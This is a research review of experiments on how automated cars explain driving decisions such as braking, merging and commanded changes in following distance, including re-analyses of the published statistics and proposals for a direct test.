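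In the "no explanation" version, the message still stated the car's status or decision. The "rational" version added the reason in neutral language, and the "affective" version added soothing words to the rational message. Comparing the first two versions therefore tests the effect of giving the reason as well as the status or decision, which is the contrast that matters for a commanded gap. However, Jin and colleagues did not vary the gap itself.

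On five-point scales, the neutral reason lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points and the soothing one by 0.34, a difference that was not reliable. Both also raised trust. The soothing version produced the most positive feelings, scoring 0.18 points above the neutral version. Intention to use automated vehicles did not differ significantly among the three versions.

Satisfaction with the messages, however, depended on the scenario and not on the style. It was lowest for vehicle following, 0.24 points below lane changing and 0.31 below emergency braking. Jin and colleagues suggest that people want transparency more when the risk is high. But viewers did not rate emergency braking as riskier than following, so either the clips failed to convey danger or something else explains the difference. Perhaps few viewers wanted an explanation of ordinary following.

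The effect of style on trust and perceived risk was similar in all three scenarios, so giving a reason may be useful even during ordinary following. Viewers can apparently find a message about following unnecessary and still trust the car a little more afterwards.

### What the analysis got wrong

Jin and colleagues collected three ratings from each of 270 people but analysed the 810 ratings as if each came from a different person. The error term in their tests has 801 degrees of freedom, which is 810 ratings minus one average for each of the nine combinations of scenario and style. The three ratings from one person are not independent, because a person who gives one high rating tends to give others.

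This makes some tests too lenient and others too strict. Different groups of people viewed different scenarios, so counting one generous viewer as three makes the groups look more reliably different than they are. Styles can be compared within each viewer, but the analysis doesn't do this. It leaves the differences between generous and harsh viewers in the noise, which makes real effects of style harder to detect. The same is true of tests for whether the effect of style depends on the scenario.

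The published figures are enough to estimate the damage. Let *r* be the average correlation between two answers from the same person, assumed equal for every pair of styles. The correct values of *F*, the statistic that compares an effect with the noise, are then

scenario: *F* / (1 + 2*r*), with 267 degrees of freedom for error

style, and style combined with scenario: *F* / (1 − *r*), with 534

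The table applies this to five of the tests, taking *r* = 0.5 as an example.

| Test | Published *F* | Corrected *F* | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, by scenario | 12.62 | 6.31 | 0.002 |
| Perceived risk, by style | 12.51 | 25.0 | below 0.001 |
| Trust, by style | 8.21 | 16.4 | below 0.001 |
| Intention to use, by style | 1.28 | 2.56 | 0.08 |
| Positive feelings, style combined with scenario | 2.05 | 4.10 | 0.003 |

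The finding of low satisfaction with messages about following still holds. Even if everyone had given the same answer three times, apart from the average effect of style, *F* would be 4.21 and *p* about 0.016. The effects on trust and perceived risk become stronger.

The finding that style had no effect on intention is much less certain. If *r* is above about 0.57, a correct analysis would find a significant effect. An *r* that high is plausible, because people are unlikely to change their minds much about buying or using an automated car between two short clips. The effect would still be small, at roughly a tenth of a point. So the data show that any change in intention was slight, but they do not establish that reasons raise trust without affecting intention.

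The correction also affects the claim that style works equally well in every scenario. For positive feelings, the difference between scenarios becomes significant if the correlation is above about 0.14. Soothing words may therefore suit some scenarios better than others, but we can't tell from the published averages whether following is one of them.

Ittner and colleagues made a similar mistake when they tested the overall reduction in discomfort. They treated 239 pairs of ratings from 40 people as independent. Unlike Jin's analysis, theirs keeps the advantage of comparing each person with themselves. But it counts six pairs from someone who likes the device as six people who like it, so the test is probably too lenient.

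### What drivers want to know when they follow

In *From Brake Lights to Beyond*, Gu, Sheng and colleagues asked drivers what information they lack. They held six focus groups in China with 38 people, including novices, experienced drivers, truck drivers and safety drivers of automated taxis. The groups discussed messages that the car ahead could show on its rear.

Many participants wanted to know about things they could not see. Thirteen mentioned obstacles in the lane, and a few each mentioned accidents, congestion or animals ahead. Ten wanted to know what the driver in front intended to do, eight wanted to know that driver's style, and five wanted to know whether the driver was tired or distracted, although six worried about privacy. These counts reflect what came up in conversation, so they don't measure how common each wish is.

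The drivers gave many reasons for their following distance that a gap in seconds doesn't convey. Thirteen of the experienced drivers said they followed more closely in congestion to stop others cutting in. Some drivers deliberately followed another car in poor visibility or when tired. Truck drivers considered whether the vehicle behind could stop. A driver with these habits will probably look for a similar reason when an automated car changes its gap, and may infer the wrong one.

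In the second part of the study, 30 experienced drivers followed a car along a straight suburban road with a speed limit of 60 km/h. A screen on the back of that car showed either an icon indicating whether the car in front of it was braking or live video of the road ahead. All but two drivers said this information would help them. Seventeen preferred the icon and six preferred the video, which three people found overwhelming. The icon also scored about 12 points higher for usability on a 100-point scale, though the published statistical test implies 34 participants, not 30.

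One participant said the icon let them keep a shorter distance because the braking of the car beyond no longer surprised them. If others react the same way, drivers might offset the safety benefit of the information by following more closely. Gu and colleagues raise this possibility but did not report driving data that could test it.

The study supports messages about causes that are out of sight, but its participants were driving themselves, so the information helped them decide what to do. An occupant whose automated car is already dropping back needs it to judge whether that response is right. The occupant might be content with less detail, or might want more because they have to be convinced.

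### The nearest experiment to a direct test

Hock, Kraus and colleagues, in *Elaborating Feedback Strategies for Maintaining Automation in Highly Automated Driving*, came closest to testing whether a stated reason stops people from overriding the automation. They put 38 people, with an average age of 24, in an automated car in virtual reality. The car drove along a foggy country road at 100 km/h until it caught up with another doing 60, then stayed behind it. Participants could take control and overtake at any time.

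One group heard nothing. A second heard a voice explain why the car was not overtaking, for example because "the fog is still too dense". A third heard the same voice and saw a virtual co-driver in the passenger seat. The first message came after 45 seconds, soon after the car slowed, and others followed about every 40 seconds. Meanwhile, the fog thinned in steps, raising visibility from 200 m to 1,100 m.

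Participants earned one euro for each kilometre they covered in four minutes, so someone who never overtook received 6 euros and someone who overtook as early as possible received 9. An accident or speeding reduced the payment to the minimum. Hock and colleagues measured how long each person left the automation on, and found that the messages made people more willing to keep it on.

The time until someone overrides the system is a more sensitive measure than the number of overrides, which was used at Karlsruhe, because it distinguishes people who lose patience after one minute from those who wait three.

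Some of the difference may have come from hearing any message at all. The group without messages was told neither what the car was doing nor why, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two kinds of information. A voice that said only "staying behind this car" might have worked just as well, by confirming that the car had noticed the slow vehicle and had not got stuck.

Participants could also partly see the reason for themselves, and it grew weaker as the fog cleared. Suppose the car accelerates from 60 to 100 km/h at 2 metres per second squared, has to gain 60 m to overtake, and meets oncoming traffic at 100 km/h. Overtaking then takes about 8 seconds and 420 m of clear road. At a visibility of 200 m the message was sound advice, but at 1,100 m it was hard to justify, yet participants still heard a reason to stay behind. Hock and colleagues describe their aim as persuasion,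 and a message scores well on their measure if it keeps the automation on, whether or not its reason still holds.

The decision also differed from a commanded gap. Participants were asked to accept a car that drove 40 km/h below its earlier speed and would not overtake, which is far more inconvenient than a longer gap at almost the same speed.

### The comparison that is missing

No experiment seems to have tested the same commanded change in following distance both with and without giving the reason for it. Jin and colleagues compared the relevant kinds of message but did not change the distance, while Hock and colleagues measured overrides after a decision that was not about following distance. If such an experiment exists, research on truck platoons is a likely place to find it, because drivers there routinely sit in vehicles whose following distance someone else has set.

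In a direct test, an automated car could follow another at 1.2 s on an apparently clear motorway. A controller orders 2.0 s because of a queue 2 km ahead, and the car drops back over about half a minute. One group of occupants receives no message, a second reads "keeping more distance", and a third reads "keeping more distance, queue ahead". The car behaves identically for all three groups. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of knowing that the change is deliberate, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the reason.

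Each occupant should probably see only one kind of message. Someone who has read "queue ahead" will remember it the next time the car drops back without explanation, which would reduce the measured difference between messages. The advance briefing at Karlsruhe probably had much the same effect. Further groups could receive a reason before the action, a reason after it, or a request for approval, as in the study by Du and colleagues.

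Experiments that compare separate groups need many participants. In the video experiment, ratings of perceived risk had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, judging by the published figures. A researcher would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points, the size of the neutral reason's effect in that experiment. With eight people per device, as in Ittner's simulator, a researcher would detect only very large effects.

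Occupants also need a motive to override. The longer gap delays them by less than a second, so a payment per kilometre would hardly tempt anyone to intervene. If other cars cut into the gap at fixed moments, all three groups would face the same provocation, and the researchers could count how many cut-ins each occupant tolerates before taking back control. Passengers who cannot intervene could press a button to show that they want to. Separate ratings of trust and of the new distance would then show whether people who let the car carry on had come to trust it or had merely put up with it.

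## Experiments on explaining driving decisions in general

Researchers have compared people who are given a reason for a car's braking, lane changes or detours with people who are given none, but this comparison is missing for following distance. How far the results apply to changes in following distance depends on the event being explained. Emergency braking is sudden, alarming and rare, whereas a car that drops back from 1.2 to 2.0 s slows only slightly, frightens hardly anyone, and may do this a dozen times on one journey. Explaining a gap change therefore relieves less fear and is more likely to annoy people through repetition.

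### The action, the reason, or both

Much of the later work builds on *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), which tested messages about automatic braking on 64 students in a simulator. The students drove, but the car braked for them when a jaywalker or debris appeared. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the rest heard nothing. "Car is braking" is what-information, which Koo and colleagues call "how" information, and "Obstacle ahead" is why-information.

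Students who heard the reason, with or without the action, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable. Their ratings averaged 24.3 points, against 21.4 for the other students, on a scale that seems to run from 4 to 40. Koo and colleagues treated this rating as a measure of both acceptance and trust, and did not ask about trust separately.

The messages also seemed to affect the students' driving. Those who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both parts. Koo and colleagues suggest that this message alone made drivers feel that the car was in charge, even though it did not steer. But running over the road edge was the only one of six driving measures to show an effect, and correcting for six tests raises the p-value from about 0.011 to 0.065.

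Koo and colleagues' claim that the combined message upset drivers has even weaker support. They define their scale so that higher scores mean better feelings, yet the drivers they describe as feeling worst have the higher of the two published averages. They also report a p-value below 0.001, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.02. Designers who leave out half of a message because of this result are relying on inconsistent numbers.

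The higher ratings for a car that gives its reason may well carry over to a gap change, though probably more weakly, because a gentle change raises fewer questions than an emergency stop. The effect on steering probably does not carry over because, although a driver using plain ACC also steers, the message "increasing distance" does not suggest that the car is handling an emergency.

Koo and colleagues also argue that stating the action is redundant because drivers can feel the car brake. That is true of an emergency stop, but a slow change of gap is easy to miss. Someone who hears only "queue ahead" may wonder whether the car will respond. The case for stating both the action and the reason is therefore stronger for a gap change than for the events Koo and colleagues tested.

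Later experiments also support the combination. In *Designing user interfaces for partially automated Vehicles*, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) cite work by Ma and colleagues (2021) in which a display of the surroundings and the planned manoeuvre raised trust more than a display of the surroundings alone. They found the same in their own experiment when the car also spoke. People interviewed about such messages also tend to prefer hearing both parts, but warn that together they can be too much information.

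Whether an explanation helps may depend on how risky the situation seems. *Information vs situation* (Tanevska and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment by Ha and colleagues (2020) that compared no explanation, a simple explanation and one that attributed the car's action to a cause. When people saw the situation as risky, they trusted the car most with no explanation and least with the causal one. The order reversed when they saw little risk. If this pattern holds for following distance, explaining a longer gap is more likely to build trust than explaining why the car has closed to 0.6 s behind another, because hardly anyone finds a longer gap dangerous.

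*Tactical-Level Explanation is Not Enough* (2022) studied how explaining lane changes affects drivers' decisions, trust and emotions. Its title suggests that a correct reason may still be too narrow. Driving researchers distinguish strategic decisions about the route, tactical decisions about manoeuvres, and operational control of the wheel and pedals. Choosing a following distance is a tactical decision, like changing lane, so this concern applies to it more directly than findings about emergency braking do. For example, the message "Queue ahead" explains why the car is leaving a longer gap, but not how long it will do so or how this will affect the arrival time.

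### Before, after or with permission

In the best-known experiment on timing, by Du and colleagues, 32 people each took four drives in a simulated level 4 car. On one drive, the car explained nothing. On another, it explained its action 7 seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it gave the explanation within a second after acting. On the remaining drive, it gave its reason and asked the person to approve the action. Each drive lasted six to eight minutes and included three unexpected events.

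The early explanation received higher trust ratings than no explanation (p = 0.013), a late explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for approval (p = 0.04). But when Du and colleagues averaged the early and late explanations, trust did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation (p = 0.48). They conclude that an explanation has to come before the car acts to increase trust.

The design cannot fully support that conclusion, because each kind of explanation was paired with different events. In the drive with early explanations, the car met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. In the drive with late explanations, it met a parked police car, a road hazard and a truck that had stopped abruptly. A truck stopping abruptly may lower trust regardless of the explanation that follows. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives, but that does not separate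 the effect of an explanation's timing from the effect of the event it explained.

Other studies point the same way. Du and colleagues list three earlier experiments in which the message came before the action and improved people's attitudes to the car. In a fourth, by Körber and colleagues (2018), drivers received an explanation after the car had asked them to take over. This improved their understanding but not their trust. Before choosing the timing of their own messages, Kim and colleagues showed 24 people videos of a car reacting to another car merging close in front. Fifteen trusted the automation more when the message came four seconds earlier, one preferred the later message, and eight had no preference.

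Du's late explanation came after the car had finished acting, so it has no close counterpart in a gap change, which takes half a minute when a car drops back to 2.0 s. The car could spend the first few seconds checking information it is not sure of and still explain the change while it is happening.

The results for asking permission depend on how the researchers measured trust. On the rating scale, the car that asked scored lower than the car that announced its action. But when people ranked the four drives at the end, they placed these two about level, and well ahead of the others. They also judged the car that asked to be less intelligent (p = 0.041). Du and colleagues suggest that the ranking may reflect people's own idea of trust, whereas the rating scale measured qualities such as competence and predictability. An occupant could similarly think less of a car that asks "More distance?"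 and still feel better about riding in it. That feeling might not last, since the car would have to ask every time it changed its gap, perhaps a dozen times.

### Speaking later, or not at all

Du and colleagues used silence as the baseline for judging explanations. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, instead asked when silence is the better choice. They put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the passenger seat of a simulated level 4 car in virtual reality. On some rides, a voice described every event as soon as it began. On others, the voice spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, according to a plan the researchers had fixed in advance.

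During each event, passengers watched the road, did a counting task on a phone that had regular pauses, or watched a video that had no pauses. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, first for the voice that always spoke, then for the selective voice. For interruption, a higher score is worse.

| Event and activity | Selective voice | Appropriate | Interrupting | Trust | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
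| Pedestrian crossing, watching road | silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 5.29 / 4.63 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Work zone, watching road | silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 5.05 / 4.71 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle, phone task | at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.56 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, phone task | 20 s later | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 4.44 / 4.88 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
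| Blocked drop-off point, video | 20 s later | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 4.73 / 5.00 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown, video | silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 4.29 / 4.98 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Of everything in the experiment, the mild slowdown most resembles a change in following distance. Passengers thought silence much more appropriate than speech in that case, and the difference was the largest of the six. They still found the message more useful than silence, but not useful enough to justify interrupting a video.

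Trust was no lower when the car slowed without an explanation, and the small rise in the table could be due to chance. The ratings for the emergency vehicle suggest how large a chance difference can be. Both voices gave the same message at the same moment, yet passengers rated the selective one 0.56 points more interrupting, a statistically significant difference. In addition, the trust question was about the voice's decision to speak or stay silent, not about the car. Passengers did rate the system's overall reliability and trustworthiness after each set of rides, and those ratings did not differ significantly between the two voices.

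These averages combine opposite reactions. Hamid and colleagues found that people who reported more trust in automated cars before the ride also favoured the selective voice more (a correlation of 0.72 for trust in its decisions). The published figures imply that someone who started at 2 out of 7 trusted the selective voice about one point less than the one that always spoke, while someone who started at 5 trusted it about one point more. In their comments, some passengers described silence as sensible restraint, but others took it as a sign that the car might not have noticed the event.

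This suggests that a spoken reason for a commanded gap would annoy many of the people who need it least and reassure those who do not yet trust the car. A setting for how much the car says could serve both groups. Several passengers asked for something in between, such as a brief acknowledgement with the details later.

Explanations may also be acceptable after a delay. Passengers found the message about a later arrival time just as useful when it came 20 seconds late, in a pause between tasks. This qualifies Du's finding that explanations have to come first, at least for events that call for no response. However, in 20 seconds a car dropping back at 1 metre a second would have completed most of the change in following distance, and a queue could have cleared.

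Hamid and colleagues did not test a written message, which an occupant can ignore more easily than a voice. They also tested the mild slowdown only while passengers were watching the video, so passengers watching the road might have reacted to it differently. When passengers were watching the road, their pupils widened more during events that the voice didn't mention. Hamid and colleagues take this as evidence that people kept responding to the scene, but it could also mean that an event was more surprising without a message. Supervising drivers are supposed to be watching the road anyway, so they have less for a message to interrupt and more need to know what the car is doing.

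### Spoken messages when another car merges

Drivers who supervised a level 2 car liked speech more. Kim and colleagues had 22 people ride along a simulated motorway at 100 km/h, with their hands on the wheel, while other cars merged in front of them. The car either braked or changed lane. Everyone experienced five versions, one without an interface and four with a bird's-eye picture of the traffic. Two of the four also spoke. The interface gave either the reason alone ("merging vehicle detected") or the reason followed by the action ("we are slowing down" or "we are changing lane"), and each type of message was tested with and without speech.

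Drivers placed the most trust in the version with speech and both parts of the message. Kim and colleagues report that it did significantly better than the two versions that gave only the reason (p = 0.029 and 0.025), but they report no such advantage over having no interface. Their stated threshold for these comparisons was 0.005, so neither difference would be significant unless the published p-values are already corrected for multiple comparisons. The results for acceptance are clearer. Drivers rated the fullest version as more useful and easier to use than no interface (p < 0.001), and ranked it first.

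Since every interface gave the reason, the experiment shows what stating the action adds to a reason. Designers of messages for a commanded gap instead need to know what a reason adds to "keeping more distance". The experiment still weakens Koo's warning against combining action and reason. Kim's drivers had four seconds to take in the message before the other car merged and did not have to steer, whereas Koo's students had about one second and were driving. Occupants of a car that is slowly dropping back have more time than either group.

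The gap left by the merging car affected drivers' trust far more than the interface did. This gap was either 5 or 25 m, equivalent to 0.18 or 0.9 s at 100 km/h. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size for trust was 0.81 for the gap, 0.72 for the automated car's response, and 0.20 for the interface. In the most critical event, with a 5 m gap and hard braking, drivers did not feel entirely safe with any of the interfaces.

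The length of a commanded gap probably also matters more than the message that explains it. Lengthening the gap may build more trust than explaining it, and a message is unlikely to make up for a gap as short as 0.2 s. Kim and colleagues tested one distance shorter than a 0.6 s gap and one longer, so their experiment does not show how much a message could help at 0.6 s.

The mildest event, with a 25 m gap and gentle braking, is the most relevant to a gap change. The interface had a significant effect on trust in that event (p = 0.021) and fell just short of significance in the most critical one (p = 0.054). Kim and colleagues found no sign that the interface's effect varied with the event, so these results do not show that messages work better in mild events. They do suggest that the benefit does not depend on fear, so messages may also help when a car changes its gap.

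The interfaces did not reduce overrides. Drivers pressed the brake in 58 of the 110 drives, with almost no difference between the five versions. Eight people braked in every version and eight never did. Drivers braked only in the most critical event, so the experiment could not show whether a message prevents overrides when the car's response is mild. In a preliminary experiment, in which each person saw only one version, drivers braked most without an interface and least with the fullest one. Stating the car's action seemed to reduce braking more in that experiment than stating the surroundings, but this difference was not significant.

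Most drivers preferred to hear about the manoeuvre. Of the 22, nine wanted speech only, ten wanted speech and a display, and three wanted a display only. But they had just watched another car squeeze in ahead of them, whereas Hamid's passengers were watching a video when their car slowed slightly. Kim and colleagues also warn that speech can become irritating over time. A supervising driver may welcome a voice the first few times the car changes its gap and prefer a line of text after that, but neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

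### A slowdown with a hidden cause

One scene in the Uppsala experiment resembles a command whose reason the occupant cannot see. Tanevska and colleagues recruited 206 drivers online and showed them still pictures of a journey in an automated car, with a short narration. In that scene, the car suddenly slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street with no visible obstacle. The next picture shows a school that trees had hidden. Half the participants saw a display with only a map and the speed. The rest saw a list of the data the car was processing and the action it recommended.

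After each picture, participants chose what they would do, from leaving everything to the car to taking over. Tanevska and colleagues converted the answers into the level of automation each person would allow. These answers are stated intentions, not actual overrides, but they are closer to behaviour than trust ratings are.

While the school was out of sight, participants with the detailed display trusted the car more, felt more comfortable and allowed it more autonomy than those with the simple display. The effect size for comfort was 0.28, which means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person with the detailed display would be more comfortable 28 percentage points more often than the person with the simple display. The effect size was 0.21 for both trust and autonomy. All three differences faded once the school came into view. People with the simple display could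 now see why the car had slowed, and their trust and comfort recovered.

This fits the prediction that an explanation helps most when its cause is out of sight, but a second scenario fits only partly. On a busy motorway, another car cut in dangerously and the automated car braked. Although everyone could see the cause, the detailed display raised trust at that moment by almost the same amount (0.20) as it had for the hidden school. It did not change how much autonomy people would allow. A visible cause therefore seems to make an explanation less important for letting the car carry on, but not for trust.

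Tanevska and colleagues made about two dozen comparisons of this kind without correcting for their number. Under a strict correction, the effect on comfort at the hidden school (p < 0.001) would remain significant, while those on trust and autonomy (p = 0.003 and 0.004) would narrowly fail to. The pictures also gave no sense of movement, and a drop to 20 km/h is much easier to notice than a car falling back by 24 m. Explaining a commanded gap is therefore likely to have a smaller benefit, which may be close to nothing if the occupant does not notice the change.

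The experiment also supports measuring trust separately from willingness to let the car carry on. People who trusted the car on the motorway tended to trust it in the suburb too (a correlation of 0.62), but the autonomy they allowed it was much less consistent (0.34). Trust seems to depend more on the person, while the autonomy people allow seems to depend more on the situation. If an experiment on gap changes measured only trust, its results could mostly reflect how much each participant already likes automated cars.

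### How much detail to give

Because the Uppsala display listed everything the car was processing, the results do not show which part helped. A short message such as "school ahead" might have worked as well. The two versions came from a workshop with 11 people. Some wanted the car to communicate only in an emergency, while others wanted to be able to check at any moment how it understood the scene. Some suggested letting users adjust the amount of information.

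People who watch videos tend to favour more detailed explanations. In *The Impact of Explanation Detail in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2023), participants saw three traffic scenarios from the driver's seat, each in two versions. The more detailed explanations generally led to a better user experience and more confidence in the system. *Balancing transparency and control* (Peintner, Manger and colleagues, 2025) examines how detail affects people's perceptions of automated cars more generally.

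Viewers' preference for detail in a few clips is a poor guide to what occupants want each time the car changes its following distance, because viewers have nothing else to do and see each explanation once. "Queue 2 km ahead, keeping 2 seconds until it clears" may be interesting at first but tedious by the tenth time. Detail could still be useful on request. The car could show "more distance, queue ahead" by default and reveal the distance to the queue, the source of the report and the expected delay at a touch. None of these experiments tested such a design.

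### Explanations combined with control

An occupant who knows why an automated car made a decision may still want to influence it. Avgousti's Delft master's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, gave 36 people both an explanation and a way to intervene in a fully automated car in virtual reality. One button instructed the car to be more careful, which made it slow down. The other reversed its decision to stop or continue.

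Everyone took three rides in the same order. The first had no explanations and no buttons, the second had only the buttons, and the third had the buttons and spoken or written explanations from the car, such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead". Half the participants heard the explanations and half read them.

At the end, 32 of the 36 people ranked the third ride as the most comfortable. This ranking cannot show how much the explanations contributed, because people had also had the most practice by then. The second ride was not a fair comparison either, because Avgousti had told people to press the buttons as often as they could, which sometimes ended in a minor collision. Still, twelve people preferred having neither buttons nor explanations to having buttons alone, so control by itself does not suit everyone.

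The 17 people who spoke positively about the buttons trusted the car more than the other 19 did (5.03 against 4.35 out of 7, p = 0.047). On this basis, Avgousti reports that the buttons significantly increased trust among people who liked them. But all 36 had the same buttons, so the difference does not show that the buttons raised anyone's trust. People who were already comfortable with automation also trusted the car more (a correlation of 0.48), and may have liked everything about it better.

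A similar comparison for explanations is harder to interpret because the reported figures are inconsistent. The 26 people who liked the explanations rated their trust in the car at 4.88 on average, against 3.77 for the others, and Avgousti calls the difference non-significant (t = 1.64). But those averages and the spread the thesis gives for each group would produce a t of about 3, which would be significant. At least one of the figures must be wrong, and even with correct figures, the comparison could only show that people who like explanations also trust the car more.

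The comparison between spoken and written explanations is sounder because Avgousti randomly assigned people to one or the other. Trust was 0.25 points higher with spoken explanations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.88, so the true difference could favour either form. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could detect only a large effect. Its results give no reason to choose voice over text for explaining a change in following distance.

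People still used the buttons when the car explained its decisions. On the third ride, they pressed them about seven times each in roughly ten minutes, although the car met only five obstacles and had explained its response to them. Some presses were probably out of curiosity, since people had practised with the buttons on the previous ride and nothing could go badly wrong. Someone with a "less distance" button in a real car might also try it at first, even if they had no objection to the gap.

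Avgousti counted a press as unnecessary if it changed the car's plan without preventing a collision, but also questions that definition. A passenger may want more room to feel comfortable, and some participants thought intervening was quite justified when it avoided hard braking at the last moment. Avgousti suggests adjustable safety margins, like the distance settings of ACC, so that the car's driving is closer to what each person wants from the start.

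A car that chooses its own following distance could easily let occupants adjust it, but this is harder when a road operator sets the target. Under the CAMP rules, the button could only increase the distance. Avgousti's design could test whether an explanation makes up for being unable to shorten the gap if it included one more ride, in which the car explains itself and the occupant has no buttons.

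## When explanations are wrong, too detailed or unwelcome

Almost all the messages in the experiments so far were true, and people heard them for an hour or two at most. A car that explains every change of following distance will sometimes give the wrong cause, and even a correct message can worry or annoy people. Several researchers have tested explanations with these problems, but for braking, merging and takeovers rather than commanded gaps.

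### A wrong reason for good driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people in the US short videos of a simulated automated car. Each person saw nine situations three times each. The car always drove lawfully, and only its spoken and written message changed between the three versions of a situation. One message was correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, mentioning a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third also gave the wrong action, announcing a merge while the car was braking.

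The first three rows of the table give average ratings from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the message | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between versions are significant (p < 0.001), and the wrong reason alone accounts for more than half of the total loss on every measure. Kaufman and colleagues call the drop in confidence surprising because the driving never changed. But the drop was partly reasonable, since a message that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist reveals a fault in how the car perceives the road. A viewer may well wonder how that fault will affect the car's driving next time.

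The experiment had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants also saw the same scene three times, which made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a single journey.

When an explanation named the wrong action, satisfaction and confidence were each about half a point lower if acting on it would have caused a crash. By that measure, displaying "closing up" while the car drops back is a fairly mild error at a gap of 2.0 s but a serious one at 0.6 s.

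A wrong reason reduced comfort less in driving situations that people judged more harmful, but more in situations they judged more difficult. Harmful situations also tended to be difficult (a correlation of 0.69), and the analysis covered only 24 situations, so it may not have separated the two effects properly. A gentle change of gap is neither harmful nor difficult, and we can't tell from these results whether people would forgive a wrong reason more easily there.

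### Precise messages that expose mistakes

Some of an automated car's perception mistakes don't affect how it drives. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether passengers are better off not hearing about them. In virtual reality, 39 people took three rides of four to five minutes in a level 4 car that explained its actions and announced what it had detected. On one ride, vague terms such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign" hid any mistakes. On another, the messages were precise and 1 in 22 was wrong, with the car announcing another car as a "van". On the third, 12 of 24 precise messages were wrong. For example, the car announced pedestrians as cyclists and a green traffic light as "switched off".

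Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Messages | Felt safe | Anxious | Wanted to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Precise, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Precise, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

The ride with frequent errors made passengers more anxious than either of the other rides (p = 0.01 and 0.003). A single error in a set of precise messages did no detectable harm.

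Omeiza and colleagues conclude that vague messages did not make passengers feel safer, even though the vague wording hid every mistake. This is right when vague messages are compared with precise ones that were nearly always correct. But passengers felt one point safer with vague messages than with precise ones that were wrong half the time. Recalculating from the published ranks gives a p-value of about 0.07 for that difference after correction for multiple comparisons, so vagueness may well have helped when the precise messages were often wrong.

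A designer could therefore make messages more or less precise depending on how reliable the car's information is. "Slow traffic ahead" remains true even if the car has mistaken a lorry for a bus, and the occupant doesn't need to know which it was. But vague wording can also hide a fault that matters. The researchers designed this experiment so that misidentifying road users was harmless. On a real street, confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian could matter because they move differently, and a passenger who never hears about such mistakes may trust the car more than it deserves.

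### A correct reason that people did not like

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, found that giving people a true reason can also make them think less of the automation. Coloured lights in a simulated car showed 54 young drivers how uncertain the automation was, from green through yellow to red. When the lights turned red, half the drivers also saw text giving the cause, such as "Dense fog area, visibility too low". In two of eight situations, the car then asked them to take over with three seconds' warning.

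Drivers who saw the text took over sooner and kept a greater margin from a collision, but their position in the lane varied more. They rated the automation less acceptable (p = 0.017) and less useful (p = 0.008) than the other drivers did, but their trust did not differ detectably (p = 0.175).

These p-values are too small. With 54 people in six groups, the tests should have at most 48 error degrees of freedom, but Huang and colleagues report 96 for the ratings and 78 for the driving data. They seem to have treated roughly two results from each person as independent, as Jin and colleagues did. If the two results correlate at 0.5, correcting for this means dividing each *F* by 1.5, which raises the p-values to about 0.05 for acceptance, 0.03 for usefulness, 0.03 for takeover time and 0.10 for lane position.

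The loss of stability is therefore doubtful. In at least one of the takeovers, drivers also had to steer around a stopped car, which increases variation in lane position even if they do it well. The quicker takeovers and lower usefulness ratings are more likely to be real.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the text seemed redundant because the lights had already warned everyone. The wording may also have mattered. "Visibility too low" implies that the car is having trouble with the fog, while "Keeping more distance in fog" implies that the car is handling it. An experiment could compare the two messages, since fog is a likely reason for a commanded gap.

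The explanation may have helped drivers calibrate their trust, even though it lowered acceptance. The automation was about to hand over control, and the drivers who valued it less were more ready to take over.

### What people learn before they drive

Drivers can also learn how a car behaves before they use it, but *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) describes many ACC users as having only a rudimentary idea of how the system works and trusting it too much.

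Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, recruited 56 people, of whom 48 finished the experiment. They sat in the passenger seat of a simulated level 4 car, holding an emergency stop button, and faced up to five hazards on each of two drives. A weak system could handle one of the five hazards, and a strong system could handle four. Between the drives, 33 of them heard why their system might fail, for instance because a cheap camera sees poorly in fog. Participants lost points for needless stops and far more for a crash.

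| | Weak system, before | Weak system, after | Strong system, before | Strong system, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (0–100) | 32.4 | 65.4 | 54.2 | 70.5 |
| Needless stops per drive | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
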